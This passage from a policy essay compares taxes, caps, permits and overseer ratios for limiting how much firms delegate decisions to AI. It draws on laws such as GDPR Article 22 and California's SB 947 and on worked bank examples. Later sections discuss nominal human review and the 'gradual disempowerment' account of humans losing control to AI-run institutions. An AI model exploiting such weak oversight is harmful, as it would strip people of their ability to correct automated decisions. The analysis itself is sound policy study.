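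A cap on installations would have fixed the quantity but left the cost to firms just as uncertain. If a cap had cut installations by 30% and the elasticity were 17, the most valuable robot that firms had to give up would have been worth only about 2% more to them than it cost, so the cap would have cost them very little. With an elasticity of 1.7, that robot would have been worth about 24% more than it cost.

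Weitzman's comparison depends on the slopes of the harm and the private value. The Korean case provides evidence about the private value but not the harm. If firms are this sensitive to the price, their private value of automation is almost flat, and a small error in a tax can move the quantity a long way. If they aren't, most of the large fall came from politics or the business cycle rather than the tax. Either possibility should concern a government that needs to keep delegation close to a particular level. Weitzman's extended formula showed that uncertainty about how firms respond to the price also counts somewhat in favor of a cap.

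A cap would not necessarily have reduced robot installations more, though. If the government had capped them at their 2016 level and they were going to fall anyway, the cap would have had no effect, but the cut in the credit gave affected firms a reason to buy fewer robots at any level of demand.

The reform also applied only to new purchases. Fewer installations slow the growth in the number of robots in use, but that number falls only if factories retire more robots than they install. Korea still had about 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, the highest density in the world, according to ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026). A government that acted only after firms had delegated too much would need a charge on use, or a cap on the total, to reduce delegation.

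Conclusions about delegation to AI are harder to draw. The robots in the data are programmable arms with three or more axes, and most do physical work by following a fixed program. A lender that rents an AI model has no machine to install and can expand or end the arrangement within a month, so it might respond to a tax faster than a factory would. The effect on jobs may also differ. The separate study of Korean manufacturers links robots to lower employment and pay, and AI to job creation and rising wages, although few of the firms had adopted much AI.

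Neither study of the reform measured human control. Researchers tracked robots, investment, employees and profits, which don't show whether people in the factories could notice a fault in an automated line and stop it. The extra 4% of staff in the unconstrained firms might have included technicians who understood the machines, but the extra workers' modest pay suggests that most of them did other work.

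## How would a cap on delegation work?

South Korean officials who wanted a particular number of robots would have had to guess how buyers would react to a smaller tax credit. A cap removes the need for that guess, but the law must still specify what to count. The cap in the bank example limited the percentage of loan applications that a model decided. Existing laws and proposals use other measures, and several would let total delegation grow without limit.

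| Form of cap | What it fixes | What can still grow | Easy way to comply without giving people more control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for one class of decisions | No decisions by AI alone in that class | AI advice within the class, AI decisions outside it | Have an employee approve whatever the model proposes |
| Maximum share of decisions | The percentage that AI makes | The number that AI makes | Add trivial human decisions |
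| Maximum number of agents | Agents in use | Work done by each agent | Use faster agents |
| Overseer ratio | Agents per human supervisor | The number of agents | Hire the cheapest supervisors |

### A ban for one class of decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that Article 22 works as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has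 objected.

Article 22 of the GDPR sets a cap of zero, with some exceptions, on fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It does not cap anything else, so a model may advise on every loan in the country as long as people make the decisions. The Court of Justice limited this kind of advice in the SCHUFA case, when it treated a credit score as the decision itself because banks almost always followed it.

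The rule may soon get weaker. A pending EU proposal to simplify data law would change Article 22, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights campaign groups, says the change would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi also warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to "a formal step". The proposal may still change. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament had to wait for Parliament to agree its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

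In 2025 the British parliament passed a replacement for Article 22 in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR. The new articles keep the ban mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A lender that used only ordinary financial data could let a model decide alone, but it would have to tell applicants about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a person intervene. These safeguards don't limit d, but they provide some human control, because a refused applicant can find out about an automated decision and try to reverse it. How much they achieve depends on how many applicants use them.

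California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the result and the employer must notify the employee in writing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027.

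Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. SB 947 does not restrict the use of AI to reject job applicants before a recruiter opens their files. Under other new California laws, hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, and lawyers may not hand over core work such as drafting briefs entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

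An employer that breaks SB 947 faces a civil penalty of $500 per violation, which is small enough that breaking the law can be cheaper than complying. If a proper review takes a manager two hours and costs $120, an employer saves money by skipping it when it expects to pay the fine in fewer than 24% of cases. The deterrent is probably stronger than this, because public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Employees can't sue under the law itself, but some may try to use a separate statute that lets workers enforce the labor code, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

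### Reserving whole jobs for people

Bill Gates would extend bans from particular decisions to entire occupations. The National (2026) quotes his prediction that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do", a domain he calls Human Reserved. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* reports that he compares it to a nature reserve, land that a society could develop but chooses not to. His examples of work better suited to people are childcare and jury service.

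Some work would be reserved for people permanently, and some only long enough to protect workers who can't realistically change careers. *Guest essay*, an abridged version of Gates's August 2026 essay, gives the example of a 55-year-old construction worker who can't simply be told to work in elder care. For a different reason, Gates thinks a robot shouldn't tell a patient that a disease is incurable, even though it could. He would also phase AI into some occupations over years or decades.

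Gates told Axios that, in an extreme version, governments might initially reserve 40% of jobs, and that he couldn't get the figure any higher. Reserving 40% of jobs is very different from capping delegation at 60%. In education and health care, Gates would let people in protected jobs use AI to get more done. A bank required to keep 40 of its 100 loan officers could still have them follow a model's score on every application. The officers would keep their jobs, but d would in practice be 100. The reservation would be better at protecting income, which is a large part of what Gates wants from it.

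Someone would also have to decide which jobs the cap covers and catch employers that cheat. Axios also raises the problem of competition from foreign companies that automate the same work. This matters more for a software company than for a kindergarten, because parents can't easily send their children to one abroad.

### A maximum share of decisions

A limit on the share of decisions that AI makes is closest to the cap in the bank example, but a firm can satisfy it by changing what it counts as a decision. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year and the law allows AI to make up to 60% of its decisions. The bank could have people decide 4,000 applications. Or it could let the model decide all 10,000 and have people make 6,667 other decisions, such as approving changes of address. The model would then make 10,000 of 16,667 decisions, or 60%. The regulator can prevent this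 by counting only loan applications, but then every industry needs its own definition of a decision.

Even a bank that complies honestly can delegate more in total. If applications double from 10,000 to 20,000, a 60 percent cap lets the model decide 12,000 of them instead of 6,000. The regulator may not mind if the cap's purpose is to keep enough loan officers for the amount of lending. But if every automated refusal adds to the harm, the cap allows the harm to double.

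The bank can also choose which applications to leave to people. It would choose the ones where the model saves it least, and the $800,000 cost of the 60% cap is based on that choice. Those might be difficult cases that need human judgment anyway, or simple ones that an officer approves at a glance. A regulator could require the bank to choose at random, so that people and the model decided similar applications and a biased model would be easy to spot. But the cost to the bank would rise to $2 million, because people would also take over applications where the model saves the most.

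### Permits that grow with use

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes the most detailed permit scheme for AI. The scheme is meant to reduce emissions and help universities and small companies compete, not to keep decisions under human control. Large AI companies would receive free annual allowances for the power they use to run models for customers. They could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, and would face harsh penalties for exceeding their allowances. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting it would damage research.

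Each company's allowances A would depend on its own amount of computation:

A = O × B × C

Here O is the number of operations the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment the regulator can make for each company. A company with twice the computation gets twice the allowances. Bornstein and Bedi chose this rule because equal allowances might force a company with hundreds of millions of users to turn some of them away. They would issue the allowances for free so that companies have less reason to move abroad.

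The formula sets a standard for efficiency but does not cap total computation. A company that exactly meets the benchmark (C = 1) receives enough allowances for all the computation it already does. If everyone's use grows, the number of allowances grows too.

Bornstein and Bedi nevertheless offer a proof that companies would compute less. In their model, x is the amount of computation, a is its cost per operation, and k describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. Without permits, a company chooses

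x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If permits trade at a price b per operation, it chooses

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, computation falls from 10 units to 5. The company's free allowances don't appear in the second formula because a company with too few must buy one for each further operation, and a company with spare ones gives up the chance to sell each one it uses. The allowance price therefore has the same effect on computation as a tax of b.

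The proof treats the allowances and the permit price as fixed, which fits badly with the allocation rule. If a company's computation this year determines its allowances next year, the company recovers part of the permit cost of each operation. If we ignore the delay, a company that exactly meets the benchmark recovers all of that cost and stays at 10 units. An efficient company that receives 1.2 allowances for every one it uses would increase its computation to about 16 units. It would use less power per operation, which serves the paper's aim, but it would also delegate more, so the rule would not suit a regulator who wanted less delegation.

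To limit the total, the regulator would have to fix the number of permits before dividing them. Bornstein and Bedi describe one method, grandfathering, which gives each company a fraction of its past amount. For delegation, this would favor firms that had already handed over the most decisions. A firm that expected the law would also have a reason to delegate more before the baseline year.

Power is a poor measure of delegation. Bornstein and Bedi cite figures showing that Google cut its emissions per prompt by a factor of more than 30. If the power needed for each loan decision fell that much, a fixed number of allowances would cover 30 times as many decisions.

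### A maximum number of agents

A regulator might limit how many coding agents a firm can run. Suppose the limit is 20 and each agent makes 50 changes a day to the firm's software, or 1,000 in total. If the firm switches to agents that work four times as fast, the total rises to 4,000 and the firm still complies. Fisheries regulators had the same problem when they limited the number of boats, because owners fitted bigger engines.

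The law would also have to define what counts as one agent. A coding agent may start several helpers, each working on part of a task, and a firm could describe the whole group as a single agent. The regulator could instead count every copy of a model running at the same time, but that number can change by the minute. Checking the count would require logs from whoever runs the model, and a token tax is hard to audit for the same reason.

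A limit on the number of agents makes most sense when the danger comes from many of them acting at once, for example if employees have to be able to stop them all in an emergency. It is less useful for loans or hiring, where one fast model can decide every case.

### An overseer for every 20 agents

An overseer ratio requires a minimum number of human supervisors for a given number of agents. Suppose a firm must employ one overseer, paid $100,000 a year, for every 20 agents. This adds $5,000 to the annual cost of each agent. The firm can have as many agents as it likes if it pays for the overseers, so the rule does not set a fixed limit on quantity.

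Suppose the nth agent is worth $25,000 − $25n a year to a firm after running costs. The firm would use 1,000 agents if there were no rule. If it must employ one overseer for every 20 agents, it stops at 800, where the next agent is worth $5,000, and employs 40 overseers. If better models then make every agent worth $10,000 more, the firm expands to 1,200 agents and 60 overseers. A tax of $5,000 per agent would have allowed the same increase, but a cap of 800 would have prevented it. An overseer ratio therefore belongs with taxes in Weitzman's comparison.

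Under the ratio, firms spend money on supervision instead of paying it to the government as a tax. The cost per agent depends on overseers' pay. With one overseer for every 20 agents, a firm that can hire overseers in another country for $20,000 each pays only $1,000 per agent. Strict qualifications would make such hiring harder. If only 500 people met them, firms could run no more than 10,000 agents in total, so the ratio would work as a real cap until more people qualified. Small firms would be at a disadvantage unless they could share overseers. A firm with five agents would still need one overseer, and at a salary of $100,000 that comes to $20,000 per agent.

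Capping the ratio of agents to overseers doesn't guarantee that overseers have enough time. If one overseer is responsible for 20 agents that each make 50 changes a day, she has about 29 seconds for each change in an eight-hour day. If the agents become four times as fast, she has about seven seconds.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of people per decision rather than per machine. It covers systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, an organization may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

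Requiring two people to check each identification also works as a charge. If each check takes five minutes of the time of an employee who costs $48 an hour, the two checks add $8 to every identification the organization acts on. It can act on as many as it can afford to check. The second person adds more protection if the two work separately. If each misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, but if the second person just trusts the first, 20% still do.

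### Should firms be able to trade permits?

When a cap does fix the total, the government has to decide whether firms may trade their shares of it. For the two banks from earlier, with private values of 100 − d and 60 − d, fixed caps of 40 each cost the banks together $400,000 more than tradable permits, which move the first bank to 60 and the second to 20. That calculation assumed that a delegated point does equal harm at either bank, however much the bank has already delegated.

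Suppose instead that the harm inside each bank is m·d²/2, in thousands of dollars, so that each further point does more harm than the last. The total harm is then

fixed caps: m(40² + 40²)/2 = 1,600m

tradable permits: m(60² + 20²)/2 = 2,000m

Trading still saves the banks $400,000, but it adds $400,000 × m of harm, so it is worse for society when m is greater than 1. A uniform tax of 40 has the same problem, because it also leads the banks to choose 60 and 20. The usual argument that taxes and permits put an activity where it is most valuable doesn't help if the activity is also most harmful there.

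The government can allow limited trading. If the second bank sells t points to the first, the banks gain 40t − t² and the harm rises by m·t², so the best amount to trade is 20/(1 + m). With m = 1, that is 10 points, which leaves the banks at 50 and 30. Society is then $200,000 better off than under either fixed caps or unlimited trading. A rule that no bank may hold more than 50 permits would produce this result, but the regulator would have to know both banks' private values to choose that limit.

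The rising tax that Kaplow and Shavell favor would achieve the same result with less information, because the regulator would need to know only how harm rises with delegation. If m = 1 and a bank has already delegated d, its next point of delegation does d thousand dollars of harm, and the tax on that point would equal the harm. The first bank would stop at 50, where its gain from another point, 100 − d, equals the tax, d. The second would stop at 30.

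None of this applies if the harm depends only on how much the two banks delegate in total. That total is 80 with or without trading, so trading saves $400,000 without adding harm. If the regulator doesn't know which firms do the most harm, Kang's argument for a separate ceiling on each firm is a reason to restrict trading even when m is small.

Trading could also give a few companies too much power over AI, which is one of Bornstein and Bedi's worries. They hope that small, efficient companies will earn money by selling allowances, but the buyers would be the companies that gain most from running more AI, and these may well be the largest. The regulator could offset this through the adjustment C, which Bornstein and Bedi suggest lowering for companies that behave like monopolists.

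### When people only approve

A cap that reserves 40% of loan decisions for people assumes that those people use their own judgment. If they approve whatever the model proposes, the bank has delegated those decisions too. There is strong evidence that this happens, though not everywhere.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, were signing refusals in batches after a computer system had flagged the claims. Formally, a doctor made every decision, but over two months the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete.

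More time and training don't fully solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to 46%.

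Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at resisting bad advice. They use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a software fault had made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. The staff also had other information about the family, whereas a doctor has no time to look at other information in 1.2 seconds.

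Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, takes a bleaker view. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that requiring oversight can make things worse by making a flawed system appear safe. The Allegheny result suggests that his conclusion is too pessimistic as a general rule, but it fits the Cigna case well.

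Nominal approval can eliminate the benefit of a cap. In the original bank example, limiting delegation to 60% cost the bank $800,000 and prevented $1.6 million of harm. If the loan officers merely approve the model's choice in half of the cases reserved for them, real delegation is 80% and the cap prevents only $800,000 of harm. Society then gains nothing if the officers cost the bank as much as before. If they merely approve the model's choice in three quarters of their cases, the cap costs more than the harm it prevents. The bank could reduce its costs by giving the officers less time per case, but that would make nominal approval more likely.

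California's lawmakers weakened SB 947 on this point. According to the California Legislature's summary, an earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The final law lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. Other evidence, such as performance reviews, is optional under the text, although PYMNTS describes it as required.

Requiring reviewers to investigate independently could change the outcome of a case. Engadget mentions complaints by Meta employees that the company's AI tools disproportionately selected for layoffs people who had taken medical leave. If a system wrongly treated medical leave as poor attendance, a reviewer who looked only at the attendance data would see the same absences and confirm the result. One who had to investigate independently would be more likely to ask why the employee was away.

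The law also leaves "primarily" undefined, as The National Law Review points out. An employer that claims the score was only one factor doesn't have to corroborate the score or send the notice, so the employee may never learn that there was a score to challenge. If a case reaches a court or the labor commissioner and the employee's side shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules, which gives careful employers a reason to keep records of their reviews.

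Britain's new rules treat a decision as fully automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and they let a government minister specify what counts as meaningful. The minister could require that reviewers have enough time and can see information beyond the model's score.

A regulator could test whether reviewers are doing their job by slipping applications with known errors into their queues. This is a better test than approval rates alone, because an officer who agrees with the model 99% of the time may be careless, or the model may be very good. Airport security similarly tests staff by projecting images of fictional weapons onto X-ray screens. The regulator could then credit the bank's reviews only in proportion to the errors its officers catch. If they caught half, the bank would have to send them 80% of its applications to comply with a 60% cap on delegation, or give them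 enough time to catch more.

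## How does the harm to human control grow as delegation grows?

The case for a cap over a tax, whatever form the cap takes, depends on how fast the harm rises as firms delegate more. The earlier examples assumed a rate of increase. But there is a detailed account of how people could lose control, and economists have worked out which instrument suits several of the ways the harm could grow.

### Losing influence a little at a time

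According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: these systems can't function without human work and thought. Shops sell what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their labor. In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology can't spread for long if it ruins the communities that believe in it.

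If AI does the work instead, all of these systems can carry on without people, and the pressure on them to serve people weakens. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone. Firms replace staff to cut costs, governments automate offices and armies to keep up with rivals, and those that hold back fall behind. A loss in one area also makes losses in other areas harder to reverse, because companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to lobby against limits on it. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worst, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later post by Kulveit, summarizes the argument as the claim that civilization serves humans mostly because they are useful to it.

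On this account, the refused loan applicant bears only part of the harm when a bank delegates its lending to AI. Replacing its loan officers also removes people who could object to an unfair lending policy, delay carrying it out or talk to a journalist.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, a partly sympathetic critic accepts that wages may disappear but doubts that everyone would lose power. People own the companies and the data centers, so the income from AI would still go to them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and hand it out. The critic worries more that a few owners and officials might end up with nearly all the power, or that AI might be badly misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with what people want. The critic considers the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI about ten times less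 likely than either of these outcomes.

This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It matters less for a government deciding whether to limit delegation, since most people own little capital and would lose their influence in either case. Owning capital also may not be enough to keep power. *Gradual Disempowerment* mentions the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

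The critic also asks whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might decide better. That may be true of loans, but an applicant, a bank or a regulator would have to establish that the model was well aligned, and they would need a way to take the decisions back from it if they were wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence shrinking would presumably resist, and the history of technology is full of conflicts and reversals. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect economic and political pressure to wear it down. California's law on automated dismissals and Gates's call for reserved jobs suggest that some resistance has already begun, though neither has yet been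 tested against firms with a lot to lose. Jedlička expects AI's path to branch, reverse or jump, which is a reason to doubt that harm to human control grows smoothly with delegation.

*Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open how the harm grows with delegation, and lists the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as an open research question. Other writers in the same tradition are more definite. According to Jedlička, Krook expects a slow decline up to a tipping point, and Kasirzadeh expects small harms to weaken society until some event causes a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the gradual loss of control as non-linear for the same reason. These accounts suggest that the harm depends on what has built up over many years and jumps at some unknown point. A threshold and a gradual build-up have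 opposite implications for the choice between a tax and a cap.

### If there is a threshold

Suppose the bank must keep enough loan officers to take over if its model fails, and the staff needed to decide 30% of applications in normal times is just enough. Delegation then does no harm as long as the model decides no more than 70% of applications (d = 70). Above 70%, the bank can no longer withdraw a faulty model, and the harm is unacceptable. The private value of delegating one more percentage point is 100 + θ − d, in thousands of dollars, where θ is again +20 or −20 with equal probability.

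A cap of 70% is ideal. The bank wants to delegate at least 80% of applications whatever θ is, so under the cap it always delegates exactly 70%. To hold the bank to 70% even when delegation is most valuable (θ = +20), a tax has to be 50. When θ is −20, the same tax cuts delegation to 30%, which costs the bank $1.2 million of private value and prevents no harm. On average, the tax costs society $600,000 more than the cap.

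Kaplow and Shavell's rising tax would do equally well here, because with this harm curve it amounts to the same cap.

Real harms rarely start so abruptly. Applicants would have trouble getting a wrong decision reversed long before the bank ran out of officers. Suppose each point below the threshold also does 40 + 0.5(d − 60) of harm, as in the earlier example with m = 0.5. The best cap is now 60. A tax of 50 still keeps the bank from going beyond 70. When θ is +20, the bank delegates 70% under the tax, which is $125,000 better for society than the 60% it delegates under the cap. When θ is −20, it delegates 30% under the tax, which is $75,000 worse than 60%. The tax is therefore better than the cap by $25,000 on average. Without the threshold, a tax of 40 would have been better by $100,000, so the threshold removes most of the tax's advantage.

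The regulator also wouldn't know that the threshold was at 70. Suppose it could be anywhere from 60 to 100 with equal probability, that crossing it does $800,000 of harm, and that delegation does no other harm. Each point beyond 60 has a 1 in 40 chance of being the one that crosses the threshold, so it adds $20,000 of expected harm. Expected harm therefore rises at a constant rate beyond 60 instead of jumping at one point, which favors a tax. With a tax of 20, the bank delegates everything when θ is +20 and 60% when θ is −20, and both are the right amounts given what anyone knows. The best cap, 80, is worse than the tax by $200,000 on average.

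But the line is flat only between 60 and 100. If crossing the threshold did $8 million of harm, each point beyond 60 would do $200,000 of expected harm, far more than it could be worth to the bank. The regulator would want the bank to stop at 60, the last level known to be safe, where the expected harm jumps from zero to $200,000 per point. A cap of 60 then beats the best tax by $800,000. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore strengthens the case for a tax only if the harm is small enough to be worth risking, and the harm that Kulveit and his coauthors describe is too large for that.

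### Crossing only once

A one-year average can also hide the effect of a permanent loss. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, warns that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can mislead when outcomes are uncertain, some are irreversible, and the government could act later.

In the example with $800,000 of harm, the tax of 20 and the cap of 80 looked equally risky. Under the tax, the bank crosses the threshold if θ is +20 but not if it is −20, while under the cap the chance of crossing is 50% in either case. Now suppose θ changes at random every year, and a bank that loses its ability to take over from the model never regains it. Under the tax, the chance that the bank has crossed the threshold rises from 50% after one year to 97% after five, because a single year with a high θ is enough. Under the cap, it stays at 50% because the bank never goes beyond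 80. If the harm is permanent, the highest level of delegation ever reached matters more than the average, and a cap limits the highest level directly.

Irreversibility can also be a reason for caution about strict limits. A bank that rebuilds its loan department to comply with a cap can't recover the cost if the danger turns out to be small. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* thinks people could understand and fix problems as they appeared, with help from AI itself. If that is right, the harm from crossing a threshold would be serious but not permanent. Kulveit and colleagues had already warned that gradual disempowerment might damage the institutions that would have to notice the problem and respond.

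To set a tax, the regulator also needs to know the largest possible θ, which a cap doesn't require. The tax of 50 kept delegation within the threshold of 70% only because θ never exceeded 20. If an unexpectedly good model raised θ to 40, the bank would delegate 90%. The regulator could guard against this by setting the tax at 70, but then the bank would delegate only 10% when θ was −20 and forgo $2.4 million. With AI improving quickly, no regulator can be confident about the upper limit of θ.

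But the cap's protection depends on enforcement. At d = 70, one more illegal point is worth $50,000 to the bank when θ is +20 and $70,000 when θ is +40. Under a tax of 50, hiding a point saves the bank $50,000 in either case. The bank therefore has the most to gain from breaking the cap when the cap is most needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends both limiting AI's autonomy and taxing its revenue, but predicts that these measures will mostly be stopgaps, because firms will try harder to get around a rule that costs them more.

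### If the harm builds up over years

After a bank buys a model to judge loans, its staff gradually lose the ability to judge them. Loan officers leave one by one, the rest get out of practice, and eventually nobody is left to train new ones. This kind of harm depends more on a stock, meaning a total that past decisions have built up, than on what the bank does this year.

Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended Weitzman's comparison to harms of this type, with carbon dioxide as their main case. Applied to the bank, their equation for the stock S in year t is

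S(t) = (1 − δ)S(t − 1) + d(t)

Here S is the bank's accumulated dependence on AI, and δ is the share of it that disappears each year as the bank hires and retrains people. If δ is 10% and the bank always delegates 60%, its dependence settles at 600 points. Delegating an extra 20 points in one year raises this by only 3%, to 620. Each of those 20 points therefore does nearly the same harm, even if harm rises steeply with dependence. Weitzman's result favors a tax in this case.

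Newell and Pizer express the tax's advantage as

σ²(b − mΩR)/(2b²)

The slope m now measures how fast the annual harm from one more unit of dependence rises as dependence grows. Ω adjusts for the fact that the harm lasts, and R for surprises that carry over from one year to the next. If surprises are unrelated, R is 1. If the harm curve doesn't change over time and the interest rate is r,

Ω = (1 + r)/(1 + r − (1 − δ)²)

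At an interest rate of 5%, Ω is about 4.4. The table applies the formula to the bank, with b = 1 and σ² = 400. In each row, the next point of delegation does $40,000 of harm when the bank delegates 60%, and would do none if the bank had never delegated anything.

| Source of the harm | Harm slope to compare with b | Tax's advantage per year |
|---|---|---|
| This year's delegation only | 0.67 | $67,000 |
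| Accumulated dependence, unrelated surprises | 0.04 | $192,000 |
| Accumulated dependence, 90% of each surprise carries over | 0.40 | $121,000 |

The tax does much better when the harm builds up slowly, but part of its advantage disappears when surprises last. If the gain from AI is unexpectedly high this year and will probably be high again next year, a bank under a fixed tax delegates too much in both years and its dependence keeps growing, which a cap would prevent. The last row assumes that this pattern has continued for many years and that the regulator hasn't changed the tax in response.

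Newell and Pizer found that, for climate change, a tax produced several times the net benefits of a quantity limit. They also noticed that when the stock is large compared with a year's additions, harm that rises steeply enough to justify a quantity limit is usually also severe enough to justify very large cuts. As a rule of thumb, they favor a tax whenever the best policy cuts emissions by less than about 40%.

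The rule has exceptions that could easily cover delegation. It doesn't apply if the stock is less than 20 times the yearly addition, or if costs and benefits diverge by more than 10% a year. The bank's dependence of 600 is only 10 times its yearly addition of 60. Most firms began delegating decisions to AI recently, so their stocks are probably even smaller relative to their yearly additions. One more year of delegation therefore makes a bigger difference to them than a year's emissions make to the atmosphere.

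Dependence can also grow without any delegation. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills once they think AI will take over the work. A student who expects models to make all loan decisions in ten years won't train as a loan officer now, whatever this year's tax or cap is. Either policy would change that decision only if the student believed it would last for years.

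If the stock also has a threshold, the two arguments apply at different times. Suppose the bank can no longer take over from its model once its dependence passes 700. It would never get there by delegating 60% a year, but at 80% a year, starting from 600, it would pass 700 in the seventh year. A tax would be safe for the first few years, and a cap would become the better choice as the bank approached the threshold. To see the threshold coming, the regulator would need figures on dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests tracking, among other things, how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. The regulator would also want to know how many people could still do the job without AI.

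### When more valuable delegation is also more dangerous

Uncertainty about harm dropped out of Weitzman's formula because it was unrelated to the bank's gains. Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, examined what happens when the two are related. In his example, strong sunshine speeds up ozone formation, which makes ozone pollution more expensive to reduce. Sunshine also brings people outdoors, where ozone does them more harm. A polluter who pays a fixed tax responds to the higher cost by polluting more on the days when pollution is most harmful.

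Let η again be an unknown amount added to the harm of every delegated point. The tax's advantage becomes

σ²(b − m)/(2b²) − cov(θ, η)/b

The covariance, cov(θ, η), is positive if harm tends to be high when the private value is high. In the example with b = 1 and m = 0.5, the tax was better by $100,000. Now suppose each point does $7,500 more harm than expected when θ is +20 and $7,500 less when θ is −20. The covariance is 20 × 7.5, or 150. When θ is +20, the bank delegates 20 points more under the tax than under the cap, and those points do $150,000 of extra harm. The tax is then worse than the cap by $50,000. The result is the same when θ is −20, because the tax cuts delegation by 20 points when it is least harmful.

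So a fairly small link between gains and harm can reverse the result. If the link were negative instead, with a covariance of −150, the tax would be better by $250,000.

### Does better AI make delegation safer?

Whether the covariance is positive depends on why delegation has become more valuable. If loan officers' wages rise, the bank gains more from using a model, but the model is no more dangerous than before. If the model gets better, the harm may change too, and there are good arguments for both an increase and a decrease.

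A better model makes fewer mistakes, so fewer applicants need a decision reversed. It might also explain its decisions more clearly or help applicants challenge them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and says that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders before they lost control. Such improvements would make the covariance negative and strengthen the case for a tax.

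But people have less reason to check a model that is nearly always right, so they are more likely to over-rely on it, as Dratsch's radiologists did. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise. It also argues that more capable systems would be better at pursuing whatever their owners reward, including goals that are bad for everyone else. A lender that profits from confusing its customers would do more damage with a better model.

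These arguments are partly about different harms. Better AI probably reduces the harm from each wrong decision, but it also makes it harder for people to notice the remaining errors and take the work back. If the limit is meant to preserve human control, the second effect matters more and a positive covariance seems more likely, but nobody has measured the covariance for any type of delegation.

### How lasting surprises create a link of their own

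Even if better AI is no more dangerous in itself, its effects on later years can link the gains from delegation to its harm. Karp and Traeger (2018) found this link when they reexamined the case for carbon taxes in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*. They consider an invention that makes it cheaper to cut emissions. The invention also lowers emissions in later years, so less carbon builds up, and a ton emitted today does less damage than it otherwise would. The cost of cutting emissions and the harm from emitting therefore fall together.

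A better model raises the private value of delegating both now and in later years, so the bank will delegate more in those years and become more dependent. If harm rises more than proportionally with dependence, a point delegated today does more harm, because the dependence it creates adds to a larger amount later.

Let φ be the rise in the harm of a point for each $1 rise in its private value. Karp and Traeger show that the tax is better only if

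m/b < 1 − 2φ

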